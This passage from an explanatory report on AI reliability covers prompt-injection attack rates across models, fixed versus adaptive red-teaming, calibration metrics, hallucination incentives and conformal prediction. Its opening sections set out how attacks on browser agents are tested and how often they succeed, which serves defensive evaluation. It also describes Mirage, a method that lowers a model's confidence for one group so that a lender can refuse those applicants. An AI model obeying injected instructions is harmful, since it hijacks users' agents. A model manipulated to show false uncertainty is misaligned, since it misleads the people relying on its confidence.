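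The 2.3% limit holds only for attackers and scenarios like those in the test. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 list the same browser rates for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so both probably used the same attacks. Professional testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model. Someone who spent a week attacking Opus 5 in auto mode might find a weakness that the test missed. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up a live test in which outside experts would attack Opus 5 directly.

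The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that the zero success rate depends on auto mode. Without auto mode or the probes, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios with extended thinking on, or 8.5%, with a Wilson interval from about 5% to 15%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The browser result supports his claim about specific cases and is compatible with his claim about prompt injection in general.

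### Several developers' models, the same attacks

Rates for different developers' models are easiest to compare when one tester runs the same attacks on all of them. Gray Swan does this with its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which it built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The version in the Opus 5 card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Opus 5's rate was 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most resistant model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% at 15 attempts.

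Opus 5's rate of 2.0% can be lower than one scenario in 28 (3.6%) because it is a probability that depends on which attacks the attacker happens to try. Each scenario has about 40 attacks. If only one attack works in one scenario and the attacker tries 15 at random, the chance of success there is 15/40, or 37.5%. If no attack works in the other 27 scenarios, the average over all 28 is 1.3%. The 2.0% may therefore come from very few working attacks.

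Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, uses a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1's rate was 0.1% at one attempt and 1.0% at 15. On this version, Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than double the 2.0% that Anthropic had reported in July. The set-up had also changed, because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave on its general blocking classifiers, which can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded about equally often whether or not this happened, so the new scenarios and attacks are the likelier reason for Opus 5's higher rate.

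Fable 5.1's low rate comes from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Opus 4.8 ended up handling about half of the coding runs, so the coding result partly measures that older model. This is the right measurement for a customer who will use the same product, but it doesn't isolate Fable 5.1's own error rate.

The best model in the September results from a developer other than Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection in this test, while the other developers' public services may have had some, which makes Anthropic's lead more impressive. The attacks came from competitions, and models attacked in those competitions usually do worse because some of the attacks were tailored to them, so Anthropic left those models out of the September comparison.

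Developers' own figures are much harder to compare, partly because developers disclose different things. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 listed a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The previous model had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, which is easy to overlook in the scores. Meta reported that its protective software reduced successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. That figure describes the software more than any particular model. In its launch materials for Gemini 3, Google claimed better resistance but gave no rate.

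### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The main argument for a fixed set of attacks is that it makes results comparable. Testers can compare two models attack by attack, and a developer can rerun the set after each update to see whether the model's resistance has fallen. Using a fixed set also costs far less than hiring experts to attack every new model.

Fixed sets of attacks become less informative as models improve. By the time of Opus 4.8, attacks in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded so rarely against Claude models that Anthropic called the measurements noisy, and has since stopped reporting them. A low rate may also show only that a developer has prepared for familiar attacks. When testers designed new attacks for 12 published defences, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero. A report of a near-zero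 rate should therefore state whether the attackers knew how the defence worked, whether they could change their attacks in response to it, and how much effort they made.

Adaptive tests come closer to what a determined attacker would do. VentureBeat cites a test by the firm Promptfoo in which the jailbreak success rate on GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. Adaptive attacks can also reveal weaknesses in particular scenarios that don't show in the average. Jain and colleagues found no clear overall difference in attack success rates between Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%). In one scenario, however, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

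The result of an adaptive test depends heavily on the attacker. Jain and colleagues pooled the attacks from their three attacking models and got up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model found. A developer who tests with one attacker may therefore miss more than half of what three would find. Error rates that developers measure with different attackers are also not comparable.

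Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and they risk detection each time they try. This argument is reasonable for an attack on one well-monitored company, but weaker for an attack on the general public, because attackers can often buy the same product and practise on their own copy. They can also plant one text where many agents will read it. If 100,000 agents each read it once and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, the expected number of victims is 200.

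A live contest can combine some of the advantages of both designs. For Opus 4.8, Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which experts attacked models from several developers in the same 12 scenarios, without knowing which model was which. They could adapt their attacks to each model's responses, and all the models faced the same group of people. The models' results can be compared within that contest, but a later contest would have different participants who might know more, so a change in a model's error rate between the two would be hard to interpret.

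## Does a model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

Error rates describe a system's predictions in bulk. Anyone who has to act on a single answer can also use the confidence that comes with it. Calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the system is right. If *ŷ* is the predicted answer, *y* the right one and *c* the confidence, a perfectly calibrated system satisfies

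$$\Pr(\hat y=y\mid c=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p,$$

so about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the wrong answers. A model that gives 51% to all its right answers and 50% to all its wrong ones discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because the answers in those two groups are right 100% and 0% of the time.

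### Ten answers, three measures

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. The first gives 70% confidence every time. The second varies its confidence, with these results:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the *n* answers into bins by confidence. It then averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin *B*, weighted by the bin's share of the answers:

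$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The second model's ECE is 0.5 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The first model's ECE is zero.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The second model scores (5 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.145, and the first scores 0.21. A model gets its best Brier score on average by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, its average score is 0.21 when it states 70% and 0.25 when it states 90%.

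The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis study, but it compares the confidence of right and wrong answers instead of the risk scores of ill and healthy patients. It is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The second model's seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them and the other six are ties, so the AUROC is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86. The first model's AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

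The first model is better by ECE, but the second is better by the other two measures. Most users would be better off with the second, because they could accept the answers it gives with 90% confidence and check the rest.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. If a share *w* of the answers has confidence *p* and accuracy *a*, and *ā* is the overall accuracy, then

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k w_k(p_k-a_k)^2-\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2+\bar a(1-\bar a).$$

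The second model's Brier score is 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.21. Poor calibration worsens the score by 0.025, but the score improves by 0.09 because the model's confidence separates the questions it can answer from those it mostly can't. The last term depends only on accuracy, so a more accurate model can have a better Brier score even if its confidence is less informative.

### How bins distort the calibration error

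Real confidence scores take many values, and ECE depends on how the tester groups them into bins. If one bin held all ten of the second model's answers, its mean confidence would be 75% and its accuracy 70%. The ECE would fall from 15 points to 5 without any change in the answers. If a model gave 99% confidence to answers that were right 91% of the time, and 91% to an equal number that were right 99% of the time, a single bin from 90% to 100% would show no calibration error.

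Narrow bins can instead make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with 70% confidence. By chance, their measured accuracy will differ from 70% by about 8 points on average. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance differences don't cancel when the bins are averaged. With 200 answers per bin, the average difference falls to about 2.6 points. A report of ECE should give the bins and the number of answers in each. Testers can also simulate a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence scores to estimate the ECE that chance alone would produce.

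Calibration is averaged over different kinds of input, even when it is measured without bins. If the mail filter reported 98% confidence on every message, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, because its error rate is 2%. But it classified only 80% of shop promotions correctly, so its confidence on those would be 18 points too high.

### Where confidence comes from

An image classifier converts its class scores into probabilities, and the highest probability is the usual measure of its confidence. A language model gives probabilities for tokens, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. This product can understate the model's confidence in an answer, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 95%, that exact wording has a probability of only about 60%, even if every alternative wording says the same thing.

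Another method is to ask the model how sure it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite evidence that a model's replies to such questions and its internal activity both help predict whether an answer is right. But telling a model to answer only if it knows may not prevent wrong answers. When they gave the open model DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

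Those three dates show how repeated answers can reveal uncertainty. If a model picked birthdays at random from the calendar, at least two of three answers would match less than 1% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence against guessing on a yes-or-no question, where two random answers match half the time. A model can also repeat the same mistake. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the right answer is 1.

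An ensemble averages the probabilities from several models trained from different random starting values, which multiplies the computation needed for training and use. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a method that needs only one training run. It saves copies of the model during training and counts how many disagree with the final prediction, giving later copies more weight. If the disagreement is too high, the method gives no answer.

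### Overconfident networks

In 2005, neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that newer networks were not well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of a five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

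Training can produce this overconfidence because the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the right answer. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence. Going from 90% to 99% on an example cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without correcting any errors. Guo and colleagues saw one network's test error fall from 29% to 27% late in training, while its probabilities fitted the test data less well.

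Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides every class score *z* by the same number *T* before converting the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

The developer chooses the *T* that best fits a separate set of labelled examples. If two classes' scores differ by 3, the confidence is 95% when *T* is 1 and 82% when *T* is 2. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that accuracy doesn't change, because the same class still has the higher score.

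Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, though they didn't claim that size was the cause. Newer results don't always follow that pattern. Of three networks that Rabanser trained on CIFAR-100, the smallest had by far the highest calibration error.

Recent language models also differ widely in calibration, as results for the agents on Princeton's tracker show. Temperature scaling could narrow the gaps between the agents' confidence and their success rates, but it could do little about the most accurate agent's poor discrimination, which is its ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures.

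### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate (the share of cases that the system answers) and, if discrimination is good, the error rate among its answers. Plotting the two rates against each other shows how many cases the system must leave unanswered to reach a given error rate. In the ten-question example, the second model has a 30% error rate if it answers everything, and no errors if it answers only the five questions on which it is 90% confident. The first model can answer fewer questions only by skipping some at random, which leaves its expected error rate at 30%.

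The best possible curve comes from a ranking that puts every right answer before every wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is *a* and its answer rate is *r*, its lowest possible error rate is

$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } r\le a,\\ 1-a/r & \text{if } r>a.\end{cases}$$

With 70% accuracy and a 90% answer rate, that minimum is about 22%. Rabanser measures how far real classifiers fall short of this curve, averaged over all answer rates. The table gives the calibration error and then the shortfall, in percentage points, for the three networks on CIFAR-100.

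| Source of confidence | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 14.2 / 8.6 | 5.2 / 3.3 | 6.6 / 3.1 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.8 / 8.5 | 4.5 / 3.3 | 5.0 / 3.2 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.9 / 6.5 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 3.0 / 2.6 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but hardly changed its shortfall in selective prediction. Selective prediction depends on the order in which the system accepts cases, so any correction that preserves the order leaves the curve unchanged. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder some cases, but Rabanser found the effect negligible.

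Ensembles reordered the cases and had the smallest shortfall for every network. Averaging several networks also often makes predictions more accurate, and that alone can reduce the shortfall, so better ranking may not explain the whole improvement. Noisy labels cause part of the shortfall, and no ranking can remove that part.

### When conditions change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to choose *T* came from the same distribution as the test data. If the data change, the old *T* may no longer suit them. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of Bayesian and other methods under distribution shift, and Rabanser cites it as evidence that many measures of uncertainty deteriorate. In Rabanser's own tests, selective prediction fell further below the ideal curve as image damage worsened, and also did worse on tissue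 slides from a new hospital. Abstaining on low-confidence cases removed fewer of the errors because more of the wrong answers had high confidence.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) measured how well confidence separated right from wrong predictions in 14 image classifiers. Confidence, taken as the highest class probability, had an AUROC of 0.920 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.835 across 19 kinds of image damage. Noise made the classifiers especially overconfident, with average confidence 38 points above accuracy.

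Label shift can also make a model's confidence wrong. Kalita and Singh trained classifiers on retinal scans, of which 47% were normal and 8% showed drusen (deposits under the retina), then tested them on a set in which all four classes were equally common. The classifiers rarely predicted drusen and found only 14% of cases on average.

If the new class shares are known, the developer can multiply each class's probability by its new share divided by its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier gives a scan a 70% chance of being normal and a 30% chance of showing drusen. If the share of normal scans has fallen from 47.2% to 25% and the share of drusen scans has risen from 8% to 25%, the correction multiplies the normal probability by 0.25/0.472 and the drusen probability by 0.25/0.08. After rescaling, the probability of drusen is 72%. In Kalita and Singh's tests,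 this correction raised the proportion of drusen cases found to 53%. It needs no retraining, but it is valid only if nothing except the class shares has changed.

### Confidence under attack

Even a perfectly calibrated model can make confident errors. If it gives 99% confidence to each of 10,000 answers, about 100 of them will be wrong, and those 100 may have a common cause. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrated its classifiers with temperature scaling before searching them for confident errors, so that poor calibration would not explain any it found.

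Attackers can also create confident errors. Kalita and Singh attacked the 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD, a gradient attack. When PGD could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, a random attacked image had higher confidence than a random ordinary one about 98% of the time. A rule that abstained at low confidence would have accepted most of the attacked images while rejecting ordinary ones.

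The researchers also tested whether predictions stayed the same after six mild changes to the image, including a slight rotation, blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score distinguished ordinary from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.73 at 8 levels and 0.83 at 2 levels.

They then designed an attack that also tried to keep its wrong predictions stable. With a strong emphasis on stability, the attack made the consistency score useless, but only 9% of attempts at 8 levels changed the prediction. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker can rarely both fool the model and keep the wrong prediction stable. With a weaker emphasis, however, 86% of attempts succeeded, and the consistency score detected them with an AUROC of only 0.67.

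Companies can manipulate their own models' confidence too. Rabanser describes a training method, Mirage, that lowers a model's confidence for a chosen group without changing its predictions. A lender could use it to refuse applicants from that group on the pretext that the model was uncertain. A calibration check can detect this, because the model would be right about that group far more often than its confidence implied. The check works only if the reference data include enough people from the group and the lender can prove that the scores come from the model it actually uses.

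### Robustness as a substitute for confidence

Kalita and Singh found that, on undamaged images, checking whether a prediction survives small changes (consistency) was a worse way to judge it than using the highest class probability (confidence) in every family of models. For image networks with only a newly trained last layer, the AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for confidence, and consistency took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Mild changes mostly flip predictions whose top two classes have similar scores, and the original output already shows which those are.

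Consistency was more useful on noisy images, where confidence was misleading. A score based on blurring alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the gap between the top two class scores. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. But when the researchers trained a combined score on clean images only, adding consistency improved its AUROC on noisy ones by 0.009. They needed labelled examples of noise to get a substantial gain, and a deployed system usually lacks these.

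Robustness can also mean withstanding changes in the model's learned probabilities instead of its input, as in Detavernier and De Bock's tests of naive Bayes classifiers. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) extends those tests to generative forests, which are related to decision trees, and compares two robustness measures with six uncertainty measures on 14 data sets.

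With ordinary training data, a robustness measure ranked first on six data sets for naive Bayes and seven for the forests, and an uncertainty measure ranked first on the rest. When the researchers cut the naive Bayes training set to 50 examples and randomly changed 20% of its feature values, robustness measures ranked first on ten of the 14 data sets. This supports the idea that robustness helps most when a model has learned the wrong distribution, at least for simple classifiers and artificial errors in the data.

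Combining robustness and uncertainty measures again often helped, but the best mix varied between data sets and was hard to choose in advance. For the forests, the mix chosen from the training data often included only one measure. On the heart-disease data, for example, it used only robustness, although uncertainty alone would have done better on the test set.

### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that language models give confident false answers partly because common tests reward guessing. They trace the errors themselves to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to produce text like its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. In that paper, "calibrated" describes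 the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not the confidence it states.

The newer argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false, and use the model's own text probabilities to classify them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error rate in generated text}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate on the test}-\frac{\text{number of valid texts}}{\text{number of false texts}}-\delta,$$

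where δ measures a kind of miscalibration that they expect to be small after this first stage. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, and each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be a very poor model of ordinary text.

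Later training could teach the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets ten right. The first scores 60 and the second 70, even though 30 of the second model's answers are wrong.

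A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this order. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and abstaining scores zero, a model with probability *p* of being right gains on average by answering only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p>t.$$

| Confidence needed (*t*) | Penalty per error | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
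| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The instructions have to state *t*, because the model can't otherwise know how much caution the test rewards.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few separate tests for false answers can't outweigh the many main benchmarks that reward guessing. They cite the 2025 AI Index report, which found that such tests had not been widely adopted. Guesses are sometimes useful, however. A programmer who can check code with automatic tests loses little from a wrong attempt, so a low *t* makes sense there, and when *t* is zero the rule becomes ordinary scoring. Because the right penalty depends on the use, one leaderboard can't suit every user.

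Penalties also increase the effect of answer-key mistakes on the score. If the key is wrong on 2 of 100 questions, a perfect model scores 98 under ordinary scoring but only 80 when *t* is 90%. The rule also tests confidence only coarsely, by checking whether it is above or below one threshold. The Brier score rewards accurate confidence at every level, but it requires the model to state its confidence as a number with each answer.

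Benchmarks may not be the main obstacle. Developers choose their own training rewards and could penalise false answers regardless of how leaderboards score them. Calibration improved among the agents on Princeton's tracker while many benchmarks still counted only successes. The argument about incentives is convincing but incomplete, because changing the scores would help only if models can identify which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

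## Can a prediction carry a guaranteed error rate after conditions change?

A model that states 90% confidence may be right less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, provides a guarantee by returning a set of answers instead of one. The developer chooses a target, such as 90%, and the sets will contain the right answer at least that often, as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones. When they don't, the developer must either make an extra assumption or accept a weaker guarantee.

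### Setting the threshold

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains step by step. Suppose a clinic has a classifier that sorts photographs of rashes into eczema, psoriasis, ringworm and scabies. For calibration, the clinic uses 999 labelled photographs that were not in the training data.

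The clinic gives each of these photographs a score, which is one minus the probability the classifier assigned to the right condition. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong. The clinic then sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, then for each new photograph the clinic returns every condition that scores 0.85 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 15%.

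If the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 60% for eczema, 25% for psoriasis, 10% for ringworm and 5% for scabies, the set contains eczema and psoriasis. If it gives eczema 97%, the set contains only eczema.

In general, with *n* calibration scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold and the set are

$$\hat q=\text{the }\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest of }s_1,\dots,s_n,\qquad C(x)=\{y: s(x,y)\le\hat q\}.$$

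The same method works for predicting a number. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) opens with a version in which the score is the distance between the prediction and the true value. The method then gives an interval that extends by the threshold on either side of the prediction.

### Why the sets contain the right answer

Together with the 999 old scores, the new photograph's score for its right condition makes 1,000 scores. The new score is unknown, but if the photograph comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. If the rank is 900 or lower, at most 899 old scores are below the new score, so it can't exceed the 900th smallest old score and the right condition is in the set. The probability of this is 900/1,000, or 90%. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

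The argument assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one source are always exchangeable. The argument holds however inaccurate the classifier is, because it uses only the ranks of the scores. But the clinic can't calibrate on the training photographs, because the classifier would probably do better on those than on new ones, and the threshold would then be too low.

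The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one set of 999 photographs, the true coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for this reason.

### Coverage for one patient

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which averages over all patients. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for a group that makes up 90% of patients, and never for the other 10%, marginal coverage is still 90%. Patients would prefer conditional coverage, which means at least 90% coverage among people with exactly their features.

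No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) restate a proof of this for numerical predictions. Any method that guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals with infinite expected length at almost every input, unless some exact inputs recur. With finely measured features such as blood pressure, no earlier patient exactly matches the new one. The relationship between features and outcome could be different at that point, so only an interval that includes every possible outcome is safe.

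Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The intervals then miss at most 0.5% of the population, which is at most 5% of any such group even if all the misses fall within it. These intervals are usually very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can make them substantially narrower.

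The requirement becomes practical if the developer names a limited number of groups in advance. The clinic could, for example, calibrate separately for children and adults and guarantee 90% for each. With eight or fewer calibration cases in a group, the formula gives a position one higher than the number of scores, so the prediction set has to contain every condition. With nine, the threshold is the largest score and the guarantee holds on average, but one calibration set in ten will give a true coverage below about 77%.

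A better score can also help, though it doesn't guarantee coverage for any group. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely. Their alternative adds up the probabilities from the most likely condition down to and including the correct one. If the rash with a 60% probability of eczema and 25% of psoriasis is psoriasis, its score is 0.85. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) is a more recent attempt to improve on marginal coverage.

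### When the inputs change

If the clinic opens a branch with much older patients, the new photographs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee for covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. They weight each calibration score by how much more common that kind of input has become, the same density ratio *w*(*x*) that reweights an error rate. The threshold is then the smallest *t* for which

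$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x_{\text{new}})}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The test used 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target of 90%. In each of 5,000 random splits, a quarter of the data trained a simple regression model, a quarter was used for calibration and half for testing. Resampling the test data created a shift by making some values of two features more common.

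| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not shifted | 90.2% |
| Ordinary | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated weights | Shifted | 91.0% |

The estimated weights came from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. Of the two classifiers tested, logistic regression had exactly the right form for the experiment's artificial shift, which made the task easier than usual. The other, a random forest, lacked that advantage and also reached 91.0%, but some of its intervals were much longer. The data had only five features, and estimating weights for photographs or text would be much harder.

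Weighting also makes the calibration data less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common approximation for the number of equally weighted cases that would be worth as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

For the mail filter whose company opened an office in Portugal, ten Portuguese messages had a weight of 25 each and 490 English ones had a weight of about 0.51 each. The 500 messages are therefore equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted ones. A new Portuguese message adds 25 to the total weight and makes up 4.8% of the new total. No threshold can then reach a target above 95.2%, so at a target of 99% the prediction set for every Portuguese message would have to be "spam or not spam".

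*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the method requires a true covariate shift and weights that are known or accurately estimated. The method would not help with a concept shift, such as the one in the shoe shop newsletter example.

### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

If the right answer becomes known soon after each prediction, the developer can correct the threshold without knowing what changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ and update it after each prediction:

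$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size, which they set to 0.005. With a 10% target miss rate, each success raises the working value by 0.05 percentage points and each miss lowers it by 0.45 points.

| Prediction | Working miss rate | Right answer in the set? | Next working miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
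| 1 | 10.00% | Yes | 10.05% |
| 2 | 10.05% | No | 9.60% |
| 3 | 9.60% | No | 9.15% |
| 4 | 9.15% | Yes | 9.20% |

At 9.15%, the clinic would use the 909th smallest of its 999 scores instead of the 900th, so its sets would be slightly larger. One miss lowers the working value as much as nine successes raise it, so the value stays level when the sets miss 10% of the time.

The guarantee follows from the fact that the working value can't drift far. Once it falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction can't miss and the value rises again. Above 100% the set is empty, and the next miss brings the value back down. Over *T* predictions, the share of misses therefore satisfies

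$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With a starting value of 10%, the right-hand side is 181/*T*, so the miss rate could still be 18 points from the target after 1,000 predictions. After 10,000, it must be within 1.8 points, but a mail filter that handles 40 messages a day would take 250 days to make that many predictions.

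This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one that an attacker chooses. But it only bounds the average, so an attacker could make the sets include the right answer in nine unimportant cases and miss it in the one that matters. Suppose conditions change so much that every right answer scores above all the old calibration scores, and the developer never updates those scores. The sets would miss 23 times in a row before the working value fell below zero. After that, there would be about nine sets containing every possible answer for each further miss. Long-run coverage would be 90%, as guaranteed, even though none of the sets would be useful.

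Real results were much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, refitting the model and the scores on roughly the last five years of data. The ordinary method's coverage sometimes moved far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% for all 12 stocks. The main chart overstates the adaptive method's usual advantage because Gibbs and Candès chose its four stocks for the ordinary method's clear failures. They also measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, in which 20 misses in a row would lower coverage by only 4 points.

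Gibbs and Candès also proved a bound for shorter periods, but it required that the size of the shift be known, the data follow a particular kind of random process, and nobody refit the model. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), describes these conditions as unrealistic and gives a similar bound without them. The method still needs the true outcome soon after each prediction, so it doesn't suit predicting whether borrowers will repay.

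### When an attacker changes the input

In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) report that small adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 photographs quickly reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal sets to near zero.

In 2021, Gendler and colleagues proposed a defence that borrows from randomized smoothing. They averaged each score over many noisy copies of the image, so that a change of limited size could raise the score by only a limited amount, and then raised the threshold by that amount. If the prediction set for the original image contained the right label, the set for the attacked image would too.

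Their proof assumed exact averages, but a computer can only estimate an average from a limited number of copies. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) showed that ignoring this error made the guarantee invalid in practice. Bounding the error for each calibration case doesn't solve the problem. If there are 10,000 cases and each bound holds with 99.9% probability, the probability that they all hold is about 0.005%.

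The repaired method uses the estimate itself as the score. This is valid because the method estimates the clean old and new cases in the same way, so their scores are still exchangeable. It then has to bound the estimation error only for the new image, once before the attack and once after. With 256 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance that each bound fails, the margin is 0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method aims for 90.2% coverage instead of 90% to allow for the two possible failures.

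With these margins, the original scores gave sets that contained every label. Yan and colleagues then transformed the scores so that fewer lay near the threshold, and raising it slightly would let in fewer extra labels. They also trained some classifiers for this purpose and used a tighter error bound on ImageNet. The table gives their smallest average set sizes.

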